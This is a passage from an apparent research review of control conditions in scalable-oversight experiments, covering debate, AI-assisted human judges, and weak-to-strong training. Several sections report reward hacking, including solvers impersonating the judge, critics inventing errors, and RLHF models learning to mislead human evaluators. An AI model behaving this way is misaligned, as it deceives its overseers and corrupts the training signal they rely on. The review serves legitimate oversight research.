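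Another control lets each model revise its answer alone, which keeps the second attempt but removes the other models' answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, with equal or lower accuracy.

Some matched tests favor debate. With ten calls to GPT-4o for each method, *MADIAVE* (2025) reports 87.9% for debate and 86.7% for voting on a task of inferring unstated product attributes. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out. More importantly, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of up to 20 times the computation of a single answer. Voting stopped improving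 earlier, while methods in which models exchange answers kept gaining, especially on harder tasks. Debate may therefore be worth the extra computation at large budgets, which the nine-answer comparisons would not show.

Majority voting can't replace a judge in scalable oversight, because it relies on the strong model's most common answer being honest. If the model consistently gives the same false answer, more votes only make that answer look more reliable. These results also come from models that all see the same question, so they aren't evidence against debates that reveal hidden evidence to a judge. But they are a reason to match compute in judged experiments too. If a debate uses six speeches, for instance, the control could collect six independent verdicts on the solution from the strong model and show the judge how many approve it.

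## People without AI help, and people given equal time

When people are the judges, a fair control has to match their time and effort as well as the computation. Someone with an AI assistant usually has more to read, and may work longer or pay closer attention. Any of these could improve the result even if the advice were worthless. The advice could also be so good that the person adds nothing. Researchers can test these explanations with four controls.

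| Control | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| People alone | People who made an effort could have done the task without help |
| People alone, with as much time as the assisted group | The extra working time produced the gain |
| The AI alone | People simply deferred to the AI |
| People given unhelpful or irrelevant assistance | Having an assistant made people more attentive, whatever its advice was |

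The unassisted control rules out differences in effort as an explanation only if both groups get the same pay and instructions. Unhelpful assistance works like a placebo in a drug trial. For example, code reviewers might see generic reminders to check unusual inputs, formatted like real AI comments. None of the experiments below used a deliberate placebo, although one of Google DeepMind's conditions came close.

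### More errors in more time

Suppose reviewers working alone find 10 errors in a document in 60 minutes, while reviewers with an AI assistant find 13 in 90 minutes. The assisted reviewers find 30% more errors but take 50% more time, so they find about 8.7 errors an hour, compared with 10 for the reviewers working alone.

The lower rate doesn't prove that the assistant was useless. People find the easy errors first, so anyone's rate drops as they go on. The useful comparison is with what the unassisted reviewers would have found in 90 minutes. If the document contains 20 errors and they find half of the remaining ones every hour, the answer is

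20 × (1 − 0.5^1.5) = 12.9

In that case the extra time explains almost the whole gain. If the document contains only 14 errors, someone with the same first-hour result would be expected to find about 11.9 in 90 minutes, so the assistant added roughly one. Experimenters don't usually know how many errors a document contains, so they have to run the equal-time control instead of calculating its result from hourly rates.

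Even an equal-time control can be unfair if assistance keeps people engaged for longer. Unassisted reviewers may run out of ideas after an hour. If they have to continue for another 30 minutes, they may reread the same pages or report doubtful errors to look busy, while the assisted group does real work for the full 90 minutes. Part of the assisted group's gain would then come from having something to do, rather than from the content of the advice. Cutting the assisted group to 60 minutes would also be unfair, because it would remove a real benefit of the assistant.

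An employer paying by the hour may not care why people keep working productively, but a researcher who wants to know whether the AI's criticisms contain useful information does. The researcher would need either the placebo condition or a payment for each valid error, to give unassisted people a reason to continue. Recording when people in both groups find each error would also help, because a total doesn't show when they stopped making progress.

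### Flaws in summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI paid labelers to look for flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Unassisted labelers had only the text and the summary. Assisted labelers also saw eight criticisms written by a language model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. The assisted labelers submitted about 50% more criticisms than the unassisted ones.

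The researchers recorded working time but did not hold it constant. They told labelers to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. Assisted labelers took slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write. This small difference is unlikely to explain the gain, so the lack of an equal-time control matters less here than it would in the 90-minute example.

Finding more criticisms is an improvement only if people aren't just accepting bad ones. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues had some labelers write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. These writers later judged whether other people had found the flaw and whether those people's other criticisms were valid. The figures for invalid criticisms below are calculated from the other rows.

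| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so assistance didn't make labelers noticeably less careful. But the number of invalid criticisms rose by about 70%, which adds real work if somebody has to check them all.

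The experiment had no AI-alone condition for the same task. Most of the criticisms that assisted labelers submitted came from the model, and the labelers edited only 15% of the ones they used. In a separate test, labelers found the model's criticisms helpful less often than human ones. But that test measured the quality of single criticisms, and the model's eight suggestions together might still have covered as many planted flaws as the assisted labelers found.

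*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) included a control condition in which people reviewed code without AI help. These reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, with a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. The study recorded this time but did not set it as a limit, and it had no equal-time group. In the team condition, contractors started from a review already written by CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, and could delete, edit or add comments.

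Other contractors then compared four reviews of the same code without knowing who had written them. They rated each review from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it missed a serious problem and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. The measure of false alarms is therefore a rating of the whole review rather than a count.

CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the deliberately inserted bugs than contractors did. In a test on naturally occurring bugs, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, but also raised more false alarms. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but had fewer false alarms.

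A model can also reduce false alarms without human help by making fewer comments. To account for this, McAleese and colleagues varied the length of CriticGPT's reviews and plotted thoroughness against false alarms. Teams of people and CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting. This is stronger evidence that people contributed than a comparison with one version of the model, because it rules out that they only made the reviews more cautious.

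The unassisted contractors may have been capable of better results. The researchers thought they did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments, and less because of gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs. A bonus for each bug found might have brought their results closer to the models', but the experiment did not test this.

In the same paper, CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person looked at the answer again with its criticism, and in 24% of cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without criticisms, the figure was 6%. Part of this fourfold difference probably comes from selection, because the 24% group included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. A better control would have been to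 have a second contractor review the same flagged answers without the criticisms.

### Doing better than both the person and the model

Bowman and colleagues measured people alone, a 52-billion-parameter model alone, and the two together on both of their tasks. Each task had five participants, but the results include only four of them. Each participant answered 100 multiple-choice questions per condition and couldn't search the web. They had five minutes per question on the QuALITY stories, with or without the model's help, and no stated limit on the MMLU exam questions.

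| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

On MMLU, the teams beat the model by 18 points when it has the simple prompt but by 10 when it has the better one, and the pattern on QuALITY is nearly the same. As in the debate experiments, a weakly prompted control makes the gain look larger. With the better prompt, the model generated 20 separate lines of reasoning and a model of human preferences chose one, so no human help was needed on individual questions.

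Combining several people's answers also changes the measured gain from assistance. On MMLU, a confidence-weighted vote of the four unassisted people scored 66.0%, level with the model's best result. The same vote among assisted people scored 78.0%, a gain of 12 points, compared with 18 without voting. On QuALITY, voting increased the gain from 28 points to 36.

Without help, the fifth participant in each group scored far higher than the others, at 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because the experiment was about people who lack the necessary knowledge or skills. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%. The exclusion makes sense for studying weak supervisors, but the results don't show whether an employer should buy an assistant or hire someone better at the task.

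The QuALITY comparison was fair in that people with and without the model both had five minutes. But the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and readers with no time limit had scored 93.5% as a group. The model was therefore a good substitute for some of the reading time, but there was no evidence that it would help someone who had finished the story. On MMLU, people with the model averaged 10.9 turns of conversation per question, so they probably spent longer on each question than people working alone.

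It is tempting to treat a team that beats both of its members as proof that people were scrutinising the model's answers. A much simpler strategy could have produced the MMLU result. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, which gives them about 57%. If they take the model's answer instead of guessing, and it is right 57% of the time on those questions too, the team scores

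43% + 57% × 0.57 = about 76%

That is almost exactly the observed score, even though nobody in the example has caught any of the model's mistakes. The calculation relies on the generous assumption that the model does equally well on questions people can't answer. Still, it shows that the unassisted and AI-alone controls together can't rule out selective deference.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations and found some evidence for this explanation. On MMLU, people took an average of 4.5 turns before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. A replication by the original team found a larger difference, 3.6 turns against 5.8. If cross-examination produced the gain, longer conversations might be expected to do better. But people also talk longer when a question is hard, which would produce the same pattern even if every extra turn helped. On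 QuALITY, the number of turns made no significant difference.

### Following the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on topics most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and the invented language Lojban. The AI's answer was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the online experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. They gave an initial answer alone, talked to GPT-3.5 without using the web, and answered again. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each option before the conversation. The median time was about seven minutes per question.

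| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the conversation | 55% |
| People after the conversation | 71% |
| The AI's first answer | 75% |

AI help raised accuracy by 16 percentage points over the unassisted answers, but people would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time (p = 0.007). Judging from the percentages, they corrected 72 of the AI's 192 wrong answers and rejected about 100 of its 576 right ones. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the AI had given the right answer during the conversation, so the person may have needed only to follow its new advice.

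Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% for people who read them and 69% for the others. When the AI was wrong, those who had read both arguments did better, which fits what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests. Offering £6 for especially useful questioning strategies also had no significant effect.

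The unassisted score in this experiment came from a first guess rather than seven minutes of work. Extra time might not have helped much without outside sources, but the experiment didn't test this. In the second experiment, which gave people a better chance to check the AI, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks and did about 20 minutes of web research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning first. Half also received a list of AI-generated questions to investigate.

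| | People | Accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and web research | Half of 106 | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with AI-generated research questions | Half of 106 | 73% | 6 points |
| Web research without AI | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions made no significant difference overall. Among the first 67 participants, the group that received them did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The groups did not differ significantly among the other 39 participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop their research early. Experts judged only about 40% of the AI's suggestions likely to guide a non-expert productively. Even poor suggestions might have helped if having more assistance made people more attentive, but the suggestions did not help.

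The ten people without AI are the nearest thing in these studies to an equal-time control. On average, they did no worse than people who had seen an answer with a 75% chance of being right. However, the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random, and with only ten people, the 95% interval for their average runs from about 64% to 82%. The AI's answer could therefore have helped or harmed by several points.

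Two of the ten unaided people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answer, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The assisted scores cluster around 75%, the score anyone would get by always following the AI. The assisted participants also became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, including when it was wrong. Many of them seem to have used the 20 minutes to find support for an answer they already expected to be right.

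### When the AI is already better

In many earlier experiments, human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the team. The researchers put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

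| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| Against the better, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Against the better, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

One of these experiments gave people the same kind of AI advice on two tasks, with different results. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. On identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

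This counts against simple assistance as a form of scalable oversight, which is mainly intended for tasks where the AI is stronger. However, Recchia and colleagues note that the negative average disappears when the analysis covers only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard also inflates it slightly when the two are close, because chance partly determines which is higher. Creative tasks had a small positive average that was not statistically significant, and their results were significantly better than those for decisions between fixed options. But most judging in oversight experiments involves decisions of the latter kind.

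### Dividing the work by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind divided the work of reviewing AI answers between people and an AI, according to the AI's confidence. They tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, which raters had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the ground truth.

The AI rater searched the web and checked each sentence 50 times. Its final rating was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with it. The researchers kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62%, and used a majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote was right 71.3% of the time.

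| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted people on the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with assisted people on the 280 | 91.3% |

The 89.3% result is a useful control because the people never saw the AI's advice. It shows how much a team can gain just because people and the AI make different mistakes. Assistance has to beat that figure before anyone can credit it with helping people judge. The 62% threshold slightly inflates the result, however, because Jain and colleagues chose it using the same sentences on which they reported the result.

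To find the best form of assistance, they tested nine displays against a no-assistance condition, using separate groups of raters. All raters could search the web themselves. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the other two in its row.

| What the AI showed raters | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
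|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those, plus its reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning followed them too readily. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

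The condition closest to a placebo is search results without selected quotations. Raters saw the usual box of AI output but scored 68.7%, not significantly above the unassisted group. With a one-round debate, which showed about twice as much text as the next longest display, raters scored 64.9%. Extra material on the screen therefore did not improve accuracy by itself. There is only moderate evidence that the quotations improved it. Raters who saw them scored higher than unassisted raters (p = 0.023), but that difference would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. They also did not score significantly higher than raters who saw search results alone.

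Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of effort by offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. Unassisted accuracy rose slightly to 68.9%, while accuracy with quotations was 72.4%. The gain from assistance fell from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant. The bonus did not significantly change accuracy in either condition, so this is only weak evidence that greater effort could replace part of the assistance.

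The improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may also partly reflect extra time and practice. Unassisted people in the first round made 25.2 ratings per hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. The assisted people behind the 91.3% figure made 14.8 per hour, or one every 4.1 minutes. Their sentences were harder, which probably explains some of the difference in speed. Many may also have had practice, because the study was open to people from earlier rounds. An equal-time control would have had equally experienced people rate the same sentences without assistance, with 4.1 minutes for each.

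A later round gives some indirect evidence of what such people could do. The raters had more practice by then, and unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and the display with the AI's verdict and confidence significantly lowered accuracy. Dividing the work between the AI and people still helped, with a score of 90.3%. Raters averaged 13.0 ratings per hour across the conditions in that round, about half the original pace, so slower work may explain as much of the improvement in unassisted accuracy as practice does.

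## Controls when the verdict trains the model

Most of the experiments so far end with a verdict on an existing answer. Even Arnesen and colleagues, who trained their debaters, reported the judge's accuracy. But oversight is meant to supply a training signal, and training changes the model's answers in response to the verdicts. A judge who is usually right about the model's current answers may therefore be wrong about the ones it learns to give later.

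When the verdict is used as a reward, the control has to be another training run with the same starting model, judge, questions and training budget, but without the protocol. For debate, the judge in the control run grades each answer without hearing from an opponent. If the judge is itself a model, the control is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Comparing a model before and after debate training isn't enough, because training against any reasonably informed judge tends to improve a model for a while.

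### Three outcomes to compare

Experimenters need to measure the trained model's true accuracy, the judge's accuracy on the model's answers before and after training, and the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy. In this invented example, the model answers 100 questions at each stage and earns a point for each answer the judge accepts.

| | Before training | After control training | After debate training |
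|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 58 | 66 |
| Right answers accepted | 50 | 56 | 55 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 30 | 9 |
| Reward | 60 | 86 | 64 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 68 | 80 |
| Reward minus right answers | 0 | +28 | −2 |

The control run shows reward hacking, in which a model gets more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Its reward rises by 26 points while its accuracy falls by 2 points. A developer without ground truth would see only the reward row and pick the wrong model.

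The gap between reward and truth can also be misleading. It is zero before training even though the judge makes 20 mistakes, because the 10 wrong answers it accepts cancel out the 10 right ones it rejects. Debate keeps the number of correct verdicts from falling here but doesn't raise it. An experiment on the original 100 answers could not have shown that debate prevents this drop.

A judge's accuracy can also fall when the model has not learned to mislead it. As the model improves, its remaining mistakes are on harder questions, which the judge probably finds harder too.

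### Human evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, avoided this problem by measuring how often people approved wrong answers on only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, small by current standards. One answered two-choice questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The 35 people who evaluated the story answers had the text and three minutes per answer. The 10 students who evaluated the programs had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

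The evaluators did not supply the reward. For the stories, it came from a reward model trained either on general chatbot preferences or on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, it came from passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| | Change in approval | Wrong evaluations | Wrong answers approved |
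|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. In the second row, evaluators became less accurate than chance. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the stories before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs afterward (558 seconds against 540).

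A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing regardless of the reward. Wen and colleagues therefore also trained models on ground truth. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so the flawed reward is the likely cause. The experiment used no debate or other oversight protocol, so it measures the problem that such a protocol would have to solve.

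### Debate training against AI feedback

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran debate and the AI-feedback control side by side in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used the verdicts to train the debaters, whereas the debates in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues only produced verdicts.

A solver wrote a solution to a competition-style maths problem, a critic argued against it, and a judge decided whether the final answer was right. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, was trained as both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts it won and the critic's was the rest, so a solver that won six got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The control removed the critic but kept the same starting model, judge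 and number of verdicts. Another run trained the solver on ground truth.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (the AI-feedback control) | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 77.3% |

Debate's 2.1-point lead over the control is 45% of the distance from the control to ground truth. The control is a stricter floor than the judge's own problem-solving score, which was 66.7% on the held-out problems. If the judge's score were the floor, debate would recover 76% of the gap to ground truth, but the control would already recover 56%.

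The 45% is also less certain than it looks, because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were one point higher or lower, the figure would be 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

Comparing peak accuracies favors the control, because its accuracy declined after the peak and only someone with ground truth would know when to stop training. Debate's accuracy levelled off near its peak, so the difference late in training was larger than two points.

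To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN the wrong answers rejected, FP the wrong answers accepted, and FN the right answers rejected. MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented example, it falls from 0.58 to 0.36 in the control run but only to 0.56 with debate. In the real experiment, it also fell steadily in the control and stayed stable for much longer with debate. The control's decline is hard to attribute to the remaining questions being harder, because the solver was getting worse as well.

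### How often the models exploited the judge

By 30% of the way through the control run, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60%, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with debate did not develop these behaviors, though they still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

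In preliminary runs with no limit on its length, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. The positive result is therefore for debate with a length limit, which the team added after the unrestricted version failed. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction, the critic would probably exploit the judge by default.

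The team tried two ways of improving training without a critic. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, and in the other, the solver had to write short numbered steps. Both did worse than the plain control, which makes it less likely that debate won only because the team had neglected the control.

Even with a word limit, the critic rarely conceded late in training, although its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are mostly unconcerned about this, because at deployment they would keep only the solver's first answer, and they would accept a dishonest critic if it made that answer more accurate. They are less comfortable with the word limit, which could also keep a critic from explaining a subtle but real flaw.

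### A control that learns as slowly

The two runs had unequal training budgets. Debate used a quarter of the other run's learning rate to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's first answer. It also needed more steps to reach its peak, and each debate required a critique as well as a solution. So debate used more computation in total, but each step changed the solver less.

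This is a problem for the main finding because a model that learns more slowly may also take longer to start exploiting the judge. With the lower learning rate, the control's accuracy might also have held up for longer, and could even have peaked higher.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from different stages of debate training, and neither role improved consistently after about 40% of the steps. Accuracy levelled off at around the same point and did not decline afterwards. That looks more like a stable contest than a slow version of the control's collapse. A control with the same low learning rate and the same number of solver updates would be a better test, and a second control could give the solver as much total computation as debate used.

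Preliminary runs also used a critic that did not learn. These runs did no better than the control, so showing the judge a critique doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

### Worse verdicts, better answers

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on maths with a weaker judge. Wells and colleagues compared the debaters with a solver trained without a critic and one trained on ground truth. Their problems were easier than those Kenton and colleagues used, and their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The solver's accuracy rose during debate training, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

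These two results can occur together because many training algorithms compare several answers to the same question, so only differences in reward matter. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to pressure the judge into rejecting answers, the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. If 60% of answers are right, the share of correct verdicts drops from 72% to 51%. But right answers still get a higher reward on average, so training still favours them, though with a weaker signal.

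DeepMind found something similar in a test with a weakened judge, which could not reason before giving its verdict and had to write fewer than 50 words. When the researchers told both players to mislead this judge, the solver soon ignored the instruction, presumably because it could win more easily by solving the problem. The critic kept inventing errors, which the judge kept accepting. The judge's verdicts got worse, yet the solver reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

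Rebuttals also mattered more in training than in the fixed transcripts of Elasky and colleagues, a possibility *When does debate help a weak judge* had left open. With DeepMind's weakened judge, both the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy held up best when the solver could reply to the critic, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critique or reply. With the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a reply.

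### A training gain without a control run

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model as the critic and has no judge. The strong model answers a question, reads the weak model's critique and tries again. The researchers keep a critique if it is relevant and the second answer is correct. They then train the strong model to respond without the critique as it would have after reading it.

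On a test of following instructions, the strong model's average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best of ten training stages but fell to 39.3% by the last, leaving a gain of about one point, which is well within sampling error.

These figures compare the model with itself before training. The experiment did not include a run with the same number of updates but without critiques, so it can't show how much the weak critic contributed. The filter also uses ground truth to decide which second answers are correct. A suitable control would let the strong model revise its answers without a critique, apply the same filter and train on the result.

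A test without training suggests that this control could matter a lot. Jin and colleagues gave the strong model 16 tries at each instruction-following task and counted a success if any try was right. The model succeeded on 77.8% of tasks with no critique and 90.8% with the weak model's critiques. It still succeeded on 88.0% when they chose critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. About four-fifths of the gain remained with these harmful critiques, so much of it may come from having a chance to revise. On hard science questions, the harmful critiques removed the whole gain.

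### Do better verdicts predict a better model?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions and varied how the judge gave its verdicts. They held the other training settings fixed, which makes this the best-matched comparison here, but they did not include debate.

In one test, the judge either marked each requirement of a good answer as true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than the true-or-false marks did in all four settings. Yet models trained on the ratings scored higher than those trained on the marks in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of about one point out of 100. With the weaker judge, they scored higher in only three of eight. Neither measure is ground truth, because a stronger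 model did the final scoring and the reference labels were the majority votes of three models.

Ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties. If eight answers to a question all get the same reward, an algorithm that compares them learns nothing from that question. A less accurate judge can therefore be more useful if it gives different scores to answers that a more accurate judge scores equally.

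A judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training sometimes go together. When the judge explained its verdict afterwards instead of beforehand, it was most accurate in five of eight settings, and the models trained on its verdicts did best in 12 of 16. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate judgments do not necessarily lead to better models.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a mathematical explanation. In a simplified model of training, a wrong reward has little effect if it goes to an answer that the model almost never gives. An error can even help, for example when a model often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one. Rewarding the mediocre answer correctly can keep training stuck there for a long time, whereas scoring it too low pushes the model away from it. In experiments with real language models, a measure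 that weighted each error by the harm it does usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the relationship could still be weak.

A reward model's accuracy better predicts its usefulness when its verdicts only select among finished answers than when they train a model. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, strongly predict how well those models pick the best of several outputs. Training results also depend on whether the reward model and the model being trained come from the same family.

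No study here shows that a protocol's gain in verdict accuracy on fixed transcripts predicts its gain after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. Their weakened judge with rebuttals began with a lower MCC than the standard judge without rebuttals, but it declined at a similar rate, and its solver ended up almost as accurate. That comparison covers only two arrangements on one kind of problem.

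## Naive fine-tuning on weak labels

Naive fine-tuning, the standard control in weak-to-strong experiments, trains the strong student on the weak supervisor's labels with the ordinary loss and no correction for label errors. Later papers mostly report their methods' gains over this control, so those gains depend on how well the experimenters ran it.

### The procedure

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pretrained but not trained further to act as chat assistants. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The team tested the models on three kinds of task: answering yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 public language datasets, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct; finding the best first move in chess puzzles; and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot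 replies a person preferred. Reward modelling matters most for alignment, because developers use such predictions as the reward in RLHF.

With a language dataset of 20,000 questions, for example, the experimenters split the questions in half, keeping related ones, such as those about the same passage, together. The supervisor learns from the first 10,000 and labels the rest for the student. The experimenters test all the models on the same separate set of questions.

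The weak labels for language tasks are soft, meaning that they are probabilities. If the supervisor gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct, the student's training target is 0.7. The three tasks also differed in other ways:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak label | A probability | The supervisor's most likely move | A probability |
| Passes through the training data (epochs) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
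| Examples per training step | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, judged by held-out weak labels | No | No |

In the code that Burns and colleagues released, the original script trains the ceiling model on the same questions as the student. A newer script saves computation by using each model trained on true answers as both a supervisor and a ceiling, so the ceiling and the student learn from different halves of the data.

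### The 2023 results

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, naively fine-tuned students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was very weak. This share (PGR) rose with the size of both supervisor and student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

On chess, PGR was above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size and near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger. On reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF would scale poorly to models more capable than their human raters.

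On chess, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested bootstrapping, in which the smallest model teaches a slightly larger one, which teaches a larger one again, until the labels reach the largest student. This raised PGR, especially for large students. But each step used a new set of 50,000 puzzles, whereas a naive student learned from one set, so some of the gain could have come from the additional puzzles. A fairer control would have trained a naive student on the same total number of puzzles. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

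For reward modelling, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. This extra step also helps a model trained on true labels, so the paper applied it to the ceiling model too. Performance gap recovered (PGR) still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

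The ordinary loss is cross-entropy. If the student gives a statement probability *p* of being true and the training target is *y*, then

CE(p, y) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a fixed target *y*, the loss is smallest when the student's prediction *p* equals *y*. If the target is 0.3, the student minimizes its loss by predicting 0.3, even if the statement is true and the student would otherwise have predicted 0.8. Naive fine-tuning therefore rewards copying the supervisor's mistakes as much as copying its correct answers.

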